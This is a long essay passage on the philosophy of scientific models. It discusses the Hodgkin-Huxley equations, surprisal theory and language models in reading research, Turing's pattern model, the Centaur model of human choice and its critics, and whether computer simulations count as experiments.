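Hodgkin and Huxley suggested that potassium might cross the membrane only where four charged particles had moved into a certain position, with n the proportion of particles in that position. But they warned that this interpretation was "unlikely to provide a correct picture of the membrane". Near the end of their paper, in a passage quoted in *Potential Controversies* (2017), they wrote that the success of their equations was no evidence that the equations were "anything more than an empirical description" of how the membrane's permeability changes. Equations of a very different form could probably have described the clamp data equally well.

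Hodgkin and Huxley had good reason to be careful, because they had given up a mechanism that reproduced one of their curves. A few years earlier, they had proposed that a negatively charged carrier molecule took sodium ions across the membrane one at a time. The current they calculated from this agreed reasonably well with the measurements 0.2 milliseconds after a sudden change of voltage. But if the carriers moved as slowly as later measurements required, a large outward current should have come before the inward one, and the experiments showed no sign of it.

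Craver and James Bogen take the warnings at face value. According to *Potential Controversies*, they regard the equations as an excellent tool for prediction but not an explanation of the impulse, and Craver compares the equations to Ptolemy's astronomy. Bogen calls n, m and h "uninterpreted weighting constants". The history gives them some support, because researchers established only later that ions pass through separate protein channels. *The crucial decade that ion channels were proven to exist* notes that Hodgkin and Huxley's papers never refer to ion channels.

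Others hold that the equations do explain, but they disagree about how much. Marcel Weber grants that n, m and h came from curve fitting and finds the explanation in the rest of the model, where differences in voltage and concentration drive identified ions across the membrane. Arnon Levy thinks more of the model is explanatory. The conductance of a stretch of membrane is the combined result of many small molecular events, and in his view Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately described the total and left out the separate events. A physicist explains the pressure of a gas in a similar way, without following each molecule.

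*Potential Controversies* also defends n, m and h. It distinguishes fitting a stock formula, such as a straight line, from estimating the numbers in a system whose structure the modeller has already proposed. It argues that Hodgkin and Huxley were doing the second, because they had reasons for making the conductances depend on voltage and not on current. It interprets their disclaimer as admitting only that they could not use the data to choose between their equations and one particular alternative.

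Its best evidence concerns interventions. The equations represent sodium inactivation, the process that shuts off the sodium current, with a separate variable, h. This implies that an experimenter could in principle remove inactivation and leave the rest of the sodium system working. Clay Armstrong, Francisco Bezanilla and Eduardo Rojas did so with enzymes in 1973. They also found that inactivation did not depend on voltage in its own right, although the equations implied that it did. If the equations could be wrong about this, then h was more than a weighting constant.

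Rosa Cao, a philosopher, and Daniel Yamins, a neuroscientist, defend abstract models more generally. They keep the demand that a model's parts map onto a mechanism but deny that the mapping has to be detailed. Biologists say that animals of the same species share a mechanism, even though no two of their brains match neuron for neuron. The mapping between a model and a brain should therefore be no stricter than the mapping between two animals' brains. This standard is attractive because it gives a reason to leave out particular details. It also helps some neural networks, whose units need not stand for single neurons. However, somebody still has to show that the mapping exists, because matching behaviour is not enough to establish it.

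Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the equations are meant to explain. They explain why the voltage rises and falls and why the impulse travels at about the speed it does, given that the conductances change with voltage in a certain way. Hodgkin and Huxley had evidence for this explanation because they had measured the separate currents. The equations don't explain why the conductances change in that way, and nobody could in 1952. The good prediction of speed supports the explanation of the impulse but gives almost no evidence about why the conductances change, since any formula that gave the same conductances would have given the same speed.

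### Surprisal and the study of reading

Psychologists who study reading are now having a similar argument about large language models. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it:

surprisal = −log p(word | context)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose a reader has read "He hated bees and feared encountering a". If the next word is "hive" with a probability of 1 in 4, its surprisal is 2 bits, while "piano", with a probability of 1 in 4,096, has a surprisal of 12 bits. Surprisal theory, which grew out of work by John Hale in 2001 and Roger Levy in 2008, holds that the difficulty of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal, so "piano" should be six times as difficult as "hive".

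Surprisal theory claims that a word's difficulty depends on the logarithm of its probability, which rules out some psychologists' view that difficulty depends on probability itself. On their view, a word with a probability of one in a million should be hardly any more difficult than "piano", whereas surprisal theory predicts that it is more difficult because its surprisal is 8 bits higher.

Surprisal theory needs a source of probabilities. Hale calculated them with a parser, a program that works out the possible grammatical structures of a sentence, so his probabilities came with a proposal about what readers represent. Researchers now mostly take the probabilities from language models, sometimes dozens or hundreds in one study, and look for the best fit to reading times. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object to treating these models as interchangeable.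 The title has a lower-case "s" because they write "Surprisal" for the theory and "surprisal" for the number that comes out of a model.

They are attacking a defence by Richard Futrell, Edward Gibson and Levy, who argued in 2020 that the theory is "representation-agnostic". Difficulty depends only on the word and its context, whether the reader is building grammatical trees, meanings or something else. They wrote that "the latent representation literally does not enter into the equation", and they count this as an advantage. The psychologist David Marr had distinguished what a system computes, and why, from how it does so, and a theory that answers only the first question does not need to choose an algorithm.

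Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three models of similar size. GPT-2 and Pythia predict the next word from the words before it. RoBERTa learned to fill in blanks using the words on both sides, so the researchers gave it the start of a sentence with a blank at the end. People had supplied about 52,000 completions for 3,085 sentences. For each completion, the researchers compared the probability from each model with the share of people who had given that completion, not with reading times.

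Pythia had the highest rank correlation with people, at 0.452, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its probabilities correlated with GPT-2's at 0.92, so the two models matched each other much more closely than either matched people.

They then used a technique called the logit lens to examine the layers through which these networks process text. It converts the activity at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In Pythia, the words that people had supplied became steadily more probable from layer to layer, whereas in GPT-2 and RoBERTa most of the change came suddenly at the end. A second experiment used 2,398 sentence openings from another collection and counted how many of a model's top ten predictions at each layer were English words. Pythia's early predictions were mostly strings of punctuation, and its count levelled off at around the tenth of 13 layers. RoBERTa's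 count started high, fell in the middle layers and rose again. GPT-2's count stayed fairly high until a dip just before the final layer.

Buxó-Lugo and colleagues conclude that the models reach similar probabilities in very different ways and that researchers should not treat them as versions of one hypothesis. They want researchers to say which models they consider plausible accounts of readers, and why, before choosing one by how well it fits the data.

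The experiments alone don't refute the defence. Futrell and colleagues claimed only that how a model computes probabilities doesn't matter to the theory, not that all models compute them in the same way. If anything, a correlation of 0.92 between GPT-2 and Pythia suggests that a researcher could often use either. But the experiments do show that a good fit from one of these models is not evidence that readers work the way that model does.

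Choosing models by their fit is a more serious problem for the defence. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler reported in 2023 that surprisal from larger language models fits human reading times less well, even though larger models are generally better at predicting text. The theory must therefore be about the probabilities that readers assign, not the most accurate ones available, and choosing a smaller model because it fits better amounts to an unstated guess about what readers know or remember. Oh and Tal Linzen have proposed making the guess explicit by limiting the memory of language models. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues criticise this as adjusting the model to match the data, but the memory limit could also serve as a hypothesis about human memory if someone tests it on data that wasn't used to make the adjustment.

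They also point to an embarrassing error in the Natural Stories Corpus, a popular collection of reading times that more than 120 papers have cited. In May 2025 its maintainers announced that the times in the original release were misaligned with the words by one position. Researchers had been reporting good fits between a word's surprisal and its neighbour's reading time. Readers often slow down one word late, which may account for some of these results. Even so, a theory about the difficulty of particular words ought to have made the mistake easier to notice.

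## The view that such a model is a source of hypotheses

McCloskey's suggestion that networks can help people develop theories also applies to any model that reproduces data but contains no general claim. On this view, a modeller doesn't have to believe the model or defend its parts. The model is useful if it leads to hypotheses worth testing, and support for those hypotheses comes from the tests, not the model.

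### Finding a hypothesis and justifying it

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished the "context of discovery", in which scientists come up with a hypothesis, from the "context of justification", in which they show there are good reasons to accept it. The usual illustration is the chemist Friedrich August Kekulé, who supposedly got the idea that benzene is a ring from a daydream about a snake eating its own tail. Gelfert (2018) says in *Models in Search of Targets* that the story may be apocryphal. Chemists' reasons for accepting the ring don't depend on the dream. For example, the ring explains why replacing any one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with chlorine gives the same compound.

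Some philosophers concluded that only justification is open to rational assessment and left the origin of ideas to psychologists. Gelfert thinks this sharp division is indefensible. One reason, which comes from Theodore Arabatzis, is that nobody can discover something that doesn't exist, so calling the benzene ring a discovery implies that someone has justified it. Another is that scientists often have reasons for taking an idea seriously before they test it. Norwood Russell Hanson argued in 1960 that they can judge whether a hypothesis is a plausible kind of conjecture before they can tell whether it is true.

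The view that models are sources of hypotheses requires only that a good reason to test a hypothesis can be a poor reason to believe it, which is a weaker claim than the sharp division.

### Exploratory models

Scientists sometimes build models before they have a workable theory of their subject, or even agree on what needs explaining. Gelfert calls these models exploratory and describes four uses for them. They can give later research a starting point, prove that a method or a kind of explanation is possible, suggest candidate explanations, and lead researchers to reconsider which phenomenon to model.

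Gelfert's main example is a model of biological patterns that Alan Turing published in 1952. In the model, two chemicals react with each other and spread through a tissue at different rates, which can produce a pattern such as spots or stripes in a tissue that was almost uniform. This is surprising because diffusion normally evens out differences.

Two cells are enough to show how it works. Let X and Y be the concentrations of the chemicals in a cell, and suppose that reactions change them at the rates

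dX/dt = 5X − 6Y + 1

dY/dt = 6X − 7Y + 1

Both rates are zero when X and Y equal 1, and in an isolated cell any small departure from these values dies away. Suppose two such cells are joined so that each chemical leaks into the cell with less of it, X at 0.5 times the difference in concentration and Y at 4.5 times. By chance, the first cell has X at 1.06 and Y at 1.02, while the second has X at 0.94 and Y at 0.98. In the first cell, reactions raise X at a rate of 0.18 and Y at 0.22, while leakage lowers X at 0.06 and Y at 0.18. The net rates are 0.12 for X and 0.04 for Y, twice the amount by which each chemical already exceeds 1, so the excess grows faster and faster. The second cell changes by the same amounts in the opposite direction. Y would normally hold X down, but it leaks too quickly out of the cell where X is high. If both chemicals leaked at the same rate, the cells would become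 identical again.

The calculation proves that reacting chemicals can create a pattern, but not that they do so in any animal. Biologists at first regarded Turing's model as elegant but irrelevant, and models with better experimental support overshadowed it for decades. Gelfert reports that new experimental techniques and computer simulations have since revived it as an account of some real patterns, and argues that its history is best explained by treating the model as a tool for exploration rather than a description of a particular organism. The example is favourable because Gelfert chose it knowing that the model had been revived. The model would have been just as exploratory if it had led to nothing, and Gelfert accepts that exploration does not guarantee results.

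An exploratory model can even represent something unreal. James Clerk Maxwell used a mechanical model of the ether, which he didn't take literally, to work out parts of his theory of electromagnetism. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use models of supersymmetric particles, which nobody has observed, to decide where in their data to look.

Feest and Devezer (2025) argue that exploratory and theoretical work need not exclude each other, and they regard systematically varying a model's settings as a crucial part of exploration. Plaut and Shallice explored in this way when they compared damaged networks.

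### Centaur

Turing knew what every term in his equations stood for. It is harder to see how a scientist could get a hypothesis from a model with billions of parameters, none of them designed to represent anything in the mind. The most ambitious attempt to do so uses Centaur, the language model that Serre and Pavlick had doubts about. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, describe how they built and tested it.

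They collected the results of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each session as text. In a game with two slot machines, for instance, one line might record that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points. They then added new parameters to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, increasing the total by 0.15 per cent. They trained only the new parameters, to raise the probability that the model gave to the choices people had made.

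Binz and colleagues scored each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the choice the person made, and averaged this over all choices. A lower score is better, and guessing at random between two options scores 0.69. For the main test, they trained Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and predicted the choices of the rest. They also tested it on three experiments that were not in the training data. The first changed the story of a game Centaur had been trained on, so that players rode magic carpets instead of spaceships. The second had three slot machines, although the training data included no game with exactly three. The third used logic questions from a law school admission test, although the training data contained no logical reasoning.

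| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

The specialised models were psychologists' models of particular tasks. For new participants, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to the choice a person made (a score of 0.44), compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur outperformed them in all but one experiment.

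These results are prediction, not accommodation, and the last three tests measure transfer. But the comparison somewhat favours Centaur. Binz and colleagues gave each specialised model one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person separately, as *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out. The specialised model for the game with three slot machines used parameters from a game with two machines, which may be why it did little better than guessing.

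Binz and colleagues make fairly careful claims about theory. They cite Newell's call for a unified theory of cognition and say that a model that predicts behaviour in many settings is a first step towards one. They leave turning Centaur into such a theory to future research. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur doesn't yet point to a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and hoped it would serve as a benchmark for new theories. The team worked through one example to show how Centaur could help with theory now.

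### From ten choices to a new rule

In the experiment they chose, people picked one of two products after seeing which of four experts had rated each one positively. The experts were 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent reliable. Psychologists had considered three strategies. A person could count the positive ratings, give more weight to those from more reliable experts, or follow the most reliable expert who rated the two products differently, a rule called "take the best".

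Binz and colleagues gave records of people's choices to DeepSeek-R1, a language model built for reasoning, and asked for an explanation. One of its explanations was that people choose the product with more positive ratings and turn to the most reliable expert only if there is a tie. The researchers wrote this two-step strategy as equations and found that it fitted the choices better than the three older strategies.

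They compared models by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards fit and penalises free parameters. Lower scores are better. The two-step strategy scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5. The strategy was therefore missing something, but they couldn't tell from the scores what it was.

To find out, they used scientific regret minimisation, a method that Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths published in 2020. A theory can fail to predict a choice because it leaves out part of how people decide, or because someone pressed the wrong key. The method helps separate these errors by comparing the theory with a flexible model that predicts well. If the flexible model predicts a choice that the theory gets wrong, the choice probably follows some pattern. If neither predicts the choice, it is more likely to be noise.

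Binz and colleagues inspected the ten choices on which Centaur had the largest advantage. In one of them, experts 1 and 4 liked product A, while experts 2, 3 and 4 liked product B. The two-step strategy selects B by three positive ratings to two, without needing the tie-break, but the participant picked A. In the other choices, people also preferred a product that had fewer positive ratings but was backed by a better expert.

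The researchers concluded that people don't switch between the two steps so strictly, and replaced them with an average:

score = σ × (take-the-best score) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

The free parameter σ lies between 0 and 1 and varies from person to person. The take-the-best score gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so each expert outweighs all the less reliable ones combined. In the example, A has a take-the-best score of 1.125 and two positive ratings, and B has a score of 0.875 and three positive ratings. The revised rule therefore favours A if σ is more than 0.8. Anyone can read this rule, and its AIC of 71.7 was slightly better than Centaur's.

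However, the Methods section describes no test of the revised rule on data other than those that suggested it. Binz and colleagues used the same test-set participants to fit all the strategies, find the ten choices and make the final comparison. The score of 71.7 is therefore accommodation. The AIC penalises the revised rule for its extra parameter, σ, but doesn't account for the researchers having chosen the rule's form after looking at the errors it had to fix. Fewer than 100 people took part in the experiment, and only about a tenth of them were in the test set.

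Binz and colleagues also concluded that people combine simple rules instead of adding up weighted ratings. This doesn't follow, because the average of two weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The revised rule gives the four experts weights of 1, 1 − σ/2, 1 − 3σ/4 and 1 − 7σ/8. With σ at 0.8, these are 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The weighted strategy that lost the comparison used 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for everyone. The result counts against those particular weights, but someone who trusts the best expert much more than the others would make the same choices as someone who averages two rules.

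The revised rule is still a good hypothesis, though, because its predictions are specific enough to be wrong. For example, someone with σ at 0.85 should side with expert 1 against experts 2 and 3, but not against 2, 3 and 4 together. Someone who counted ratings would go against expert 1 both times, and someone who used take the best would follow expert 1 both times. A psychologist could estimate σ for new participants from some of their choices and test whether it predicts the others.

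### Objections to Centaur as a theory

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, praise the collection of data behind Centaur but argue that the model leads away from a unified theory of cognition. They hold that theories of cognition are about mechanisms, and Centaur proposes none. They also argue that Centaur rules nothing out. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become more available over time, or people to remember long lists better than short ones, but researchers could train Centaur to reproduce either pattern. If its predictions had been no better than chance, nobody would have known whether to blame the training data, the training method or any of the 70 billion parameters. Orr and colleagues conclude that "Centaur isn't even wrong", borrowing the phrase from the physicist Wolfgang Pauli.

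This is Green's objection to connectionist networks again. It is a good reason not to call Centaur a theory, but a much weaker reason not to use the model to find hypotheses. Regret minimisation needs a model that can pick up regularities no theory predicts, so flexibility is useful.

Orr and colleagues also calculate that Centaur has about 7,000 parameters for every choice in its data. But training adjusted only the added parameters, roughly ten per choice, and Centaur also did well on people outside the training data, so overfitting can't explain its success. Their stronger objection is that Binz and colleagues did not compare Centaur with any model built in Soar or ACT-R, although researchers have used both for decades to explain behaviour in detail.

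In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), Bowers, Puebla and colleagues complain that nobody has severely tested Centaur on the specific effects that psychologists use to tell theories apart. They also report that it behaved wildly implausibly when they made simple changes to experiments or gave it absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) explains that Centaur receives the complete history of a session as text and can retrieve information from it, whereas a person has to remember what happened, so the difference in memory isn't surprising.

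These differences matter more for some uses than for others. In the product example, the researchers inspected choices that real people had made, so the pattern they found was at least present in human behaviour. Binz and colleagues also suggest examining Centaur's internal workings for hypotheses about how people represent knowledge. That is riskier, since what a researcher finds there may exist only because Centaur doesn't have to remember anything.

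### Removing the task

Several groups have asked what information Centaur's predictions depend on. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that Centaur could predict better than specialised models even when the text described no task. On other tasks, it did worse than the specialised models when Xie and Zhu removed the history of choices. People often repeat or alternate their choices, and Xie and Zhu think much of Centaur's advantage comes from such habits.

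Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the text for the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were removed, and on two when only the choices were left. Liu and Ding also replaced the instructions with one to answer "J" every time. Centaur mostly did not follow this instruction and again beat the specialised models on all four tasks. Its predictions were always best with the original text, however, so the text other than the choices made some difference.

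Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions. The test with the false order is weak evidence for this, because Centaur is meant to predict what a participant will do next. If the record shows that someone has pressed other keys all along, it is sensible to predict that they will keep ignoring the order. Liu and Ding's other results are harder to dismiss. They also mean that regret minimisation could pick out a choice that Centaur predicted from a participant's habit of repeating a key, which would reveal nothing about how the participant weighs experts.

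Predicting the next choice is also easier than behaving like a person throughout an experiment. In a game of 100 rounds with two slot machines, the first machine might pay out 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, until the rates swap after round 50. A player might stay with the first machine until round 55 and then switch for good. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be wrong only once after the first round, but if it played the game itself, it would never switch.

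Namazova and colleagues ran a game like this, using simulations of a standard learning model instead of human players. Centaur predicted the simulated players' choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself it responded only weakly to the swap. In some runs it never switched, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's own play was closer to the expected pattern.

Namazova and colleagues also used human data from the "horizon task", in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Centaur did not show this effect when it played by itself. Binz and colleagues had reported that Centaur explored about as much as people and earned a similar reward, averaging 54.1 points to people's 52.8. The two groups measured different things. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine at each stage, and a model can match people's average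 without matching them at each stage. On a card-sorting test from outside Centaur's training data, a specialised model predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did.

These failures are a problem for another proposal by Binz and colleagues, to try out new experiments on Centaur before running them on people. They matter less for regret minimisation, which needs only predictions of the next choice.

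### Small models and the noise ceiling

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data as Centaur. A model with 600 million parameters could match their reproduction of Centaur on new participants if they trained enough added parameters. In the eight models they compared most closely, size hardly mattered on familiar experiments, where scores ranged from 0.509 to 0.537. It mattered much more on eighteen new experiments, where larger models did better and scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033. Centaur's accuracy on the experiments it was built from therefore doesn't come from its size, though size does help with transfer to new experiments.

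They also repeated the tests with missing information, using 27 experiments and these eight models. To measure how much of a model's success survived a change to the text, they calculated

retention = (ln k − score with altered text) / (ln k − score with full text)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. Retention is 1 if nothing is lost and 0 if the model does no better than guessing. It was 0.84 without the instructions. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of what participants saw and the results they got with vague phrases such as "some points", it fell to −0.12. With only a minimal instruction and the choices left, it was −0.26. Masking the details accounted for 75.7 per cent of the total loss.

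This is good evidence that the models don't generally predict well from people's habits alone. Oh and Gobet say that Xie and Zhu's result holds for the two sequential tasks the studies share, but not on average across the 27 experiments. The exact percentage deserves some caution because some of the loss may have come from the strange wording. A model that merely lacked information could score 0 by giving every option the same probability, so a negative score means that the models made confident but wrong predictions.

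Oh and Gobet state plainly that their models "are not theories of cognition", because they propose no mechanism and don't explain how anyone makes a choice. They offer them instead as a way to estimate the noise ceiling, the best accuracy that any model could reach on a dataset given the randomness in it. Suppose that someone who faces the same decision many times picks A on 80 per cent of occasions, at random. The best possible model gives A a probability of 0.8 every time, and its average score is

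−0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2 = 0.50

A theory that scores 0.50 on these choices has captured everything predictable about them, even though it gets one choice in five wrong, so a theory that scores 0.60 has missed something. Without knowing the ceiling, a psychologist couldn't tell whether a score of 0.60 was due to a failure of the theory or to erratic behaviour.

The ceiling is hard to measure in most experiments because each choice can depend on earlier ones. Binz and colleagues estimated it for two experiments where they could, and Centaur's predictions were substantially better than the estimated ceiling. The estimates treated each choice as independent, but Centaur could use a person's earlier choices. When Binz and colleagues made it predict each choice separately, it only matched the specialised models and reached about half of the estimated ceiling. So Centaur's advantage in these two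 experiments came from using the person's earlier choices.

A trained model may instead underestimate the ceiling. Its accuracy shows that at least that much of the behaviour is predictable, but a better model might predict more. Oh and Gobet's models reached similar scores despite their different sizes, which suggests that they were close to some limit. But they all learned from the same data by the same method, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that the method could have caused the limit. They also say that nobody has validated such estimates for experiments unlike those in the training data, and those are the experiments for which a psychologist would most want an estimate.

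### Dreams and success rates

A critic could object that being a source of hypotheses is hardly an achievement. If a hypothesis gets all its support from later tests, it doesn't matter where it came from, and a dream would be as good a source as a model trained on ten million choices.

The usual reply is that sources differ in how often their suggestions survive testing. A laboratory that can test ten hypotheses a year should expect two successes a year from a source that is right one time in five, but only one every five years from a source that is right one time in fifty. The philosopher Thomas Nickles uses the term "heuristic appraisal" for judging how promising an idea or technique is before the results are in. Gelfert notes that scientists make such judgments at every stage of research because their time and money are limited. Other people can also run a model again on other experiments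 and count its successes, which they can't do with a dream.

This reply makes a model's value as a source of hypotheses an empirical question, and there is little evidence on it so far. Oh and Gobet describe an encouraging precedent from 2023, in which researchers trained neural networks on 82.8 million moves in a game called 4-in-a-row. The networks exposed systematic failures, which the raw data alone had not revealed, in a model of how people plan. But once such failures are found, someone still has to propose a correction that survives testing.

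Binz and colleagues report one correction and no test of it on new data. They chose it from several explanations by DeepSeek-R1 and don't report how the others would have done, so even a success with new participants wouldn't show how often such corrections work. Before crediting Centaur with the result, someone would need to ask other psychologists to improve the two-step strategy by looking at its worst errors without Centaur's predictions. The pattern in those ten choices is simple enough that they might have found it that way.

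## What a simulation can test, and the view that models are judged by their purpose

Binz and colleagues propose trying out new experiments on Centaur before running them on people, which treats the model as a stand-in for an experimental subject. Climate scientists have even more reason to use models as stand-ins, because they have only one Earth to observe. On the website RealClimate, climate scientists describe their models as "virtual laboratories". If running a model were a kind of experiment, a model that had reproduced existing data might also supply new evidence.

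### Whether a run is an experiment

Some philosophers think simulations are experiments in the full sense. In a 2001 defence of atmospheric modelling, Norton and Suppe wrote that "simulation modeling is just another form of experimentation". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they held that a scientist can use a simulation as an instrument for detecting real phenomena, provided certain formal relations hold between the model, the system it represents and the computer. An objection in the encyclopedia is that few simulations meet these conditions, because nearly all idealise and approximate.

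In *Does matter really matter?* (2009), the philosopher of science Wendy Parker (not the Parker who wrote the tidal manual) makes the more modest claim that a simulation study is a material experiment on a programmed computer. A computer is a physical object, and someone who enters starting values and reads the output is intervening on that object and observing what it does. Margaret Morrison argues from physics. Much of what astrophysicists do happens after a telescope has recorded its data, when they change values in a model of a star to see what would follow. If this is experimental work, Morrison sees little reason to separate it from simulation.

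Beisbart (2017), in *Are computer simulations experiments?*, agrees that simulations and experiments have a lot in common. In both, scientists vary the conditions, get results they could not foresee and check that the results are not artefacts. But he argues that an experimenter has to intervene on a system and observe that same system to learn how it reacts, and people who run simulations seldom observe the computer in this sense. If the number 1.2 on a printout is the surface temperature of a simulated star, the astronomer learns nothing from it about the processor, and on a shared network may not know which machine ran the simulation. Parker points out that hardware faults can spoil a simulation's results. Beisbart replies that they can also spoil a stored file, and nobody thinks that opening a file is an experiment.

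The astronomer doesn't intervene on the star either. Beisbart's most important argument uses the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. They needed many assumptions to design the apparatus and interpret its readings, but those assumptions did not settle what they would find. A simulation of the same experiment would have to assume, at least implicitly, whether the Earth moves relative to the ether, and its result would follow from that. A physicist of the time who had only simulated the experiment would probably have "found" the motion that Michelson and Morley failed to find.

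### A run as a long argument

If simulations are not experiments, we need some other account of how they produce knowledge. Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, say that they are arguments. (This is John Norton, not Suppe's co-author.) They illustrate the point with a pendulum. Its angular acceleration at any moment is −(g/L) sin θ, where θ is its angle from the vertical, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity. A simple program treats the acceleration as constant for a short time, works out the new angle and speed, and repeats the calculation from there. For a pendulum one metre long that starts at rest at 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), the angle after a step of 0.02 seconds is

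0.2 − ½ × 9.81 × sin 0.2 × 0.02² = 0.1996

A patient person could check this step and every later one. The run is a long derivation from the equation and the starting position, and it adds no information about pendulums beyond what those two contain.

Monte Carlo simulations, which use random numbers, look more like experiments because nobody knows in advance which numbers will come up. Beisbart and Norton estimate π/4 by averaging √(1 − x²) over random values of x between 0 and 1. One series of runs gave 0.816 with 100 values, 0.796 with 1,000 and 0.785 with 10,000, compared with a true value of 0.7854. The random numbers can come from a roulette wheel, a Geiger counter or an ordinary program without affecting the estimate, provided they are evenly spread. The run therefore doesn't investigate the wheel or the counter, and its designers try to make the result depend on chance as little as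 possible.

A reply, *Why computer simulations are not inferences*, accepts that simulations follow the logic of valid arguments but denies that scientists use them or learn from them as they do with arguments. It calls them "surrogate experiments", which scientists knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system. This may well be a better description of how modellers work, but it doesn't undermine Beisbart's point about the ether, because an experiment on the wrong kind of system can't reveal something that only the right kind would do.

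### Being surprised and being confounded

Modellers often say their models surprise them, which seems odd if a model contains only what they put into it. Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, allows that models can surprise economists but argues that only experiments can confound them. An economist can in principle trace a model's unexpected result back to its assumptions, whereas people in a laboratory can behave in ways that no existing theory explains. For example, they may choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Economists first suspected that the design of the experiments caused these "preference reversals", and accepted them as real only when they persisted through many variations of the design. Morgan adds that experimenters have to leave their subjects enough freedom to behave unexpectedly. If the rules of the experiment determine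 the behaviour, the experiment can neither confirm a theory nor refute it.

Parke (2014) disagrees in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*. Some biologists used Avida, a program in which small self-copying programs mutate and compete for computing time, to study a population that couldn't adapt. They tested a copy of each new mutant in a separate environment and deleted any mutant that did better than its predecessors. The population adapted anyway, because some mutants responded to the inputs used in the test environment by performing worse there, so the biologists did not delete them. Parke compares this with discoveries such as Barbara McClintock's finding that maize genes can move from one place on a chromosome to another, and concludes that both simulations and experiments can surprise researchers.

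Parke is right that researchers' astonishment is a poor way to tell simulations from experiments. But McClintock's finding overturned a belief about chromosomes, while the belief overturned by the Avida result was about a testing procedure in Avida. That result may have suggested something about living populations, but a biologist would have had to study living populations to find out whether it was true. *The Argument from Surprise* (Currie, 2017) distinguishes two sources of surprise that fit these cases, bringing ideas into contact with new observations and putting together different parts of what we already know. Simulation usually supplies the second, which can still be very valuable because people are bad at seeing what their own assumptions imply.

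### What a run can establish

A run shows what follows from a model's assumptions, as long as the program calculates correctly. It can show how high the tide in Bombay harbour would be after dredging if the equations, the depth soundings and the driving tide are all correct. A run can also show that certain assumptions are enough to produce a result, as Schelling's board did, and that some assumptions are consistent with each other.

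Someone still has to measure the depth of the harbour, or ask households what they want. Refuting anything also requires observations. Hodgkin and Huxley could calculate the current that their carrier molecules would produce, but only measurements on real nerve fibres gave them a reason to abandon the idea.

A simulation whose results contradict a hypothesis can seem to refute it by itself. Beisbart points out that the results count against the hypothesis only if the model has independent support, since otherwise the error may lie in the model.

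When a model does have such support, running it can be as good as an experiment or better. Parke's example is the angle between the chemical bonds in a molecule such as DNA after one atom replaces another. Chemists know enough about bonding to calculate the new angle, and in straightforward cases they would gain nothing by making the molecule. They would be much less willing to calculate the effect of a new combination of drugs on the human body. In both cases the simulation's authority comes from earlier observations, but there are more relevant ones for the bond angle than for the drugs.

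### Winsberg's three features

Most simulations fall somewhere between bond angles and drug combinations. The philosopher Eric Winsberg describes the reasoning scientists use to justify simulation results as downward, motley and autonomous. It is downward because modellers start from an accepted theory and work towards a particular case. It is motley because the theory isn't enough, so they add approximations, measured values, programming tricks and sometimes assumptions that contradict the theory. It is autonomous because scientists tend to simulate things for which they have little data, so they can't justify every result by comparing it with observations.

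A climate model has all these features. Its designers begin with the physics of moving air and water. Clouds are too small for the model's grid, so the designers represent them with simplified formulas, a practice known as parametrisation. The model's projections for the year 2100 can't yet be checked against measurements. Winsberg argued that such cases needed a new account of justification, because philosophers had mostly studied how observations support theories and had paid little attention to how scientists get from a trusted theory to a trustworthy result.

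Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, reply that none of the three features is new. Physicists working with pencil and paper also begin with a theory, leave things out and add fudge factors, as they did when they modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. The features also don't make a result credible. Some economists' models of the business cycle start from theory, use many approximations and aren't simply summaries of data, yet few people trust their results. Winsberg told Frigg and Reiss that he meant the features as facts that any account of justification has to explain, not as reasons for trusting a simulation. They accept this but say that the same is true of complicated models in general, computerised or not.

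Winsberg has also answered that the novelty lies in having all three features at once. Parker raises the separate objection that these features describe physics much better than the social sciences. Schelling's model isn't downward, because he had no established theory of neighbourhoods to start from.

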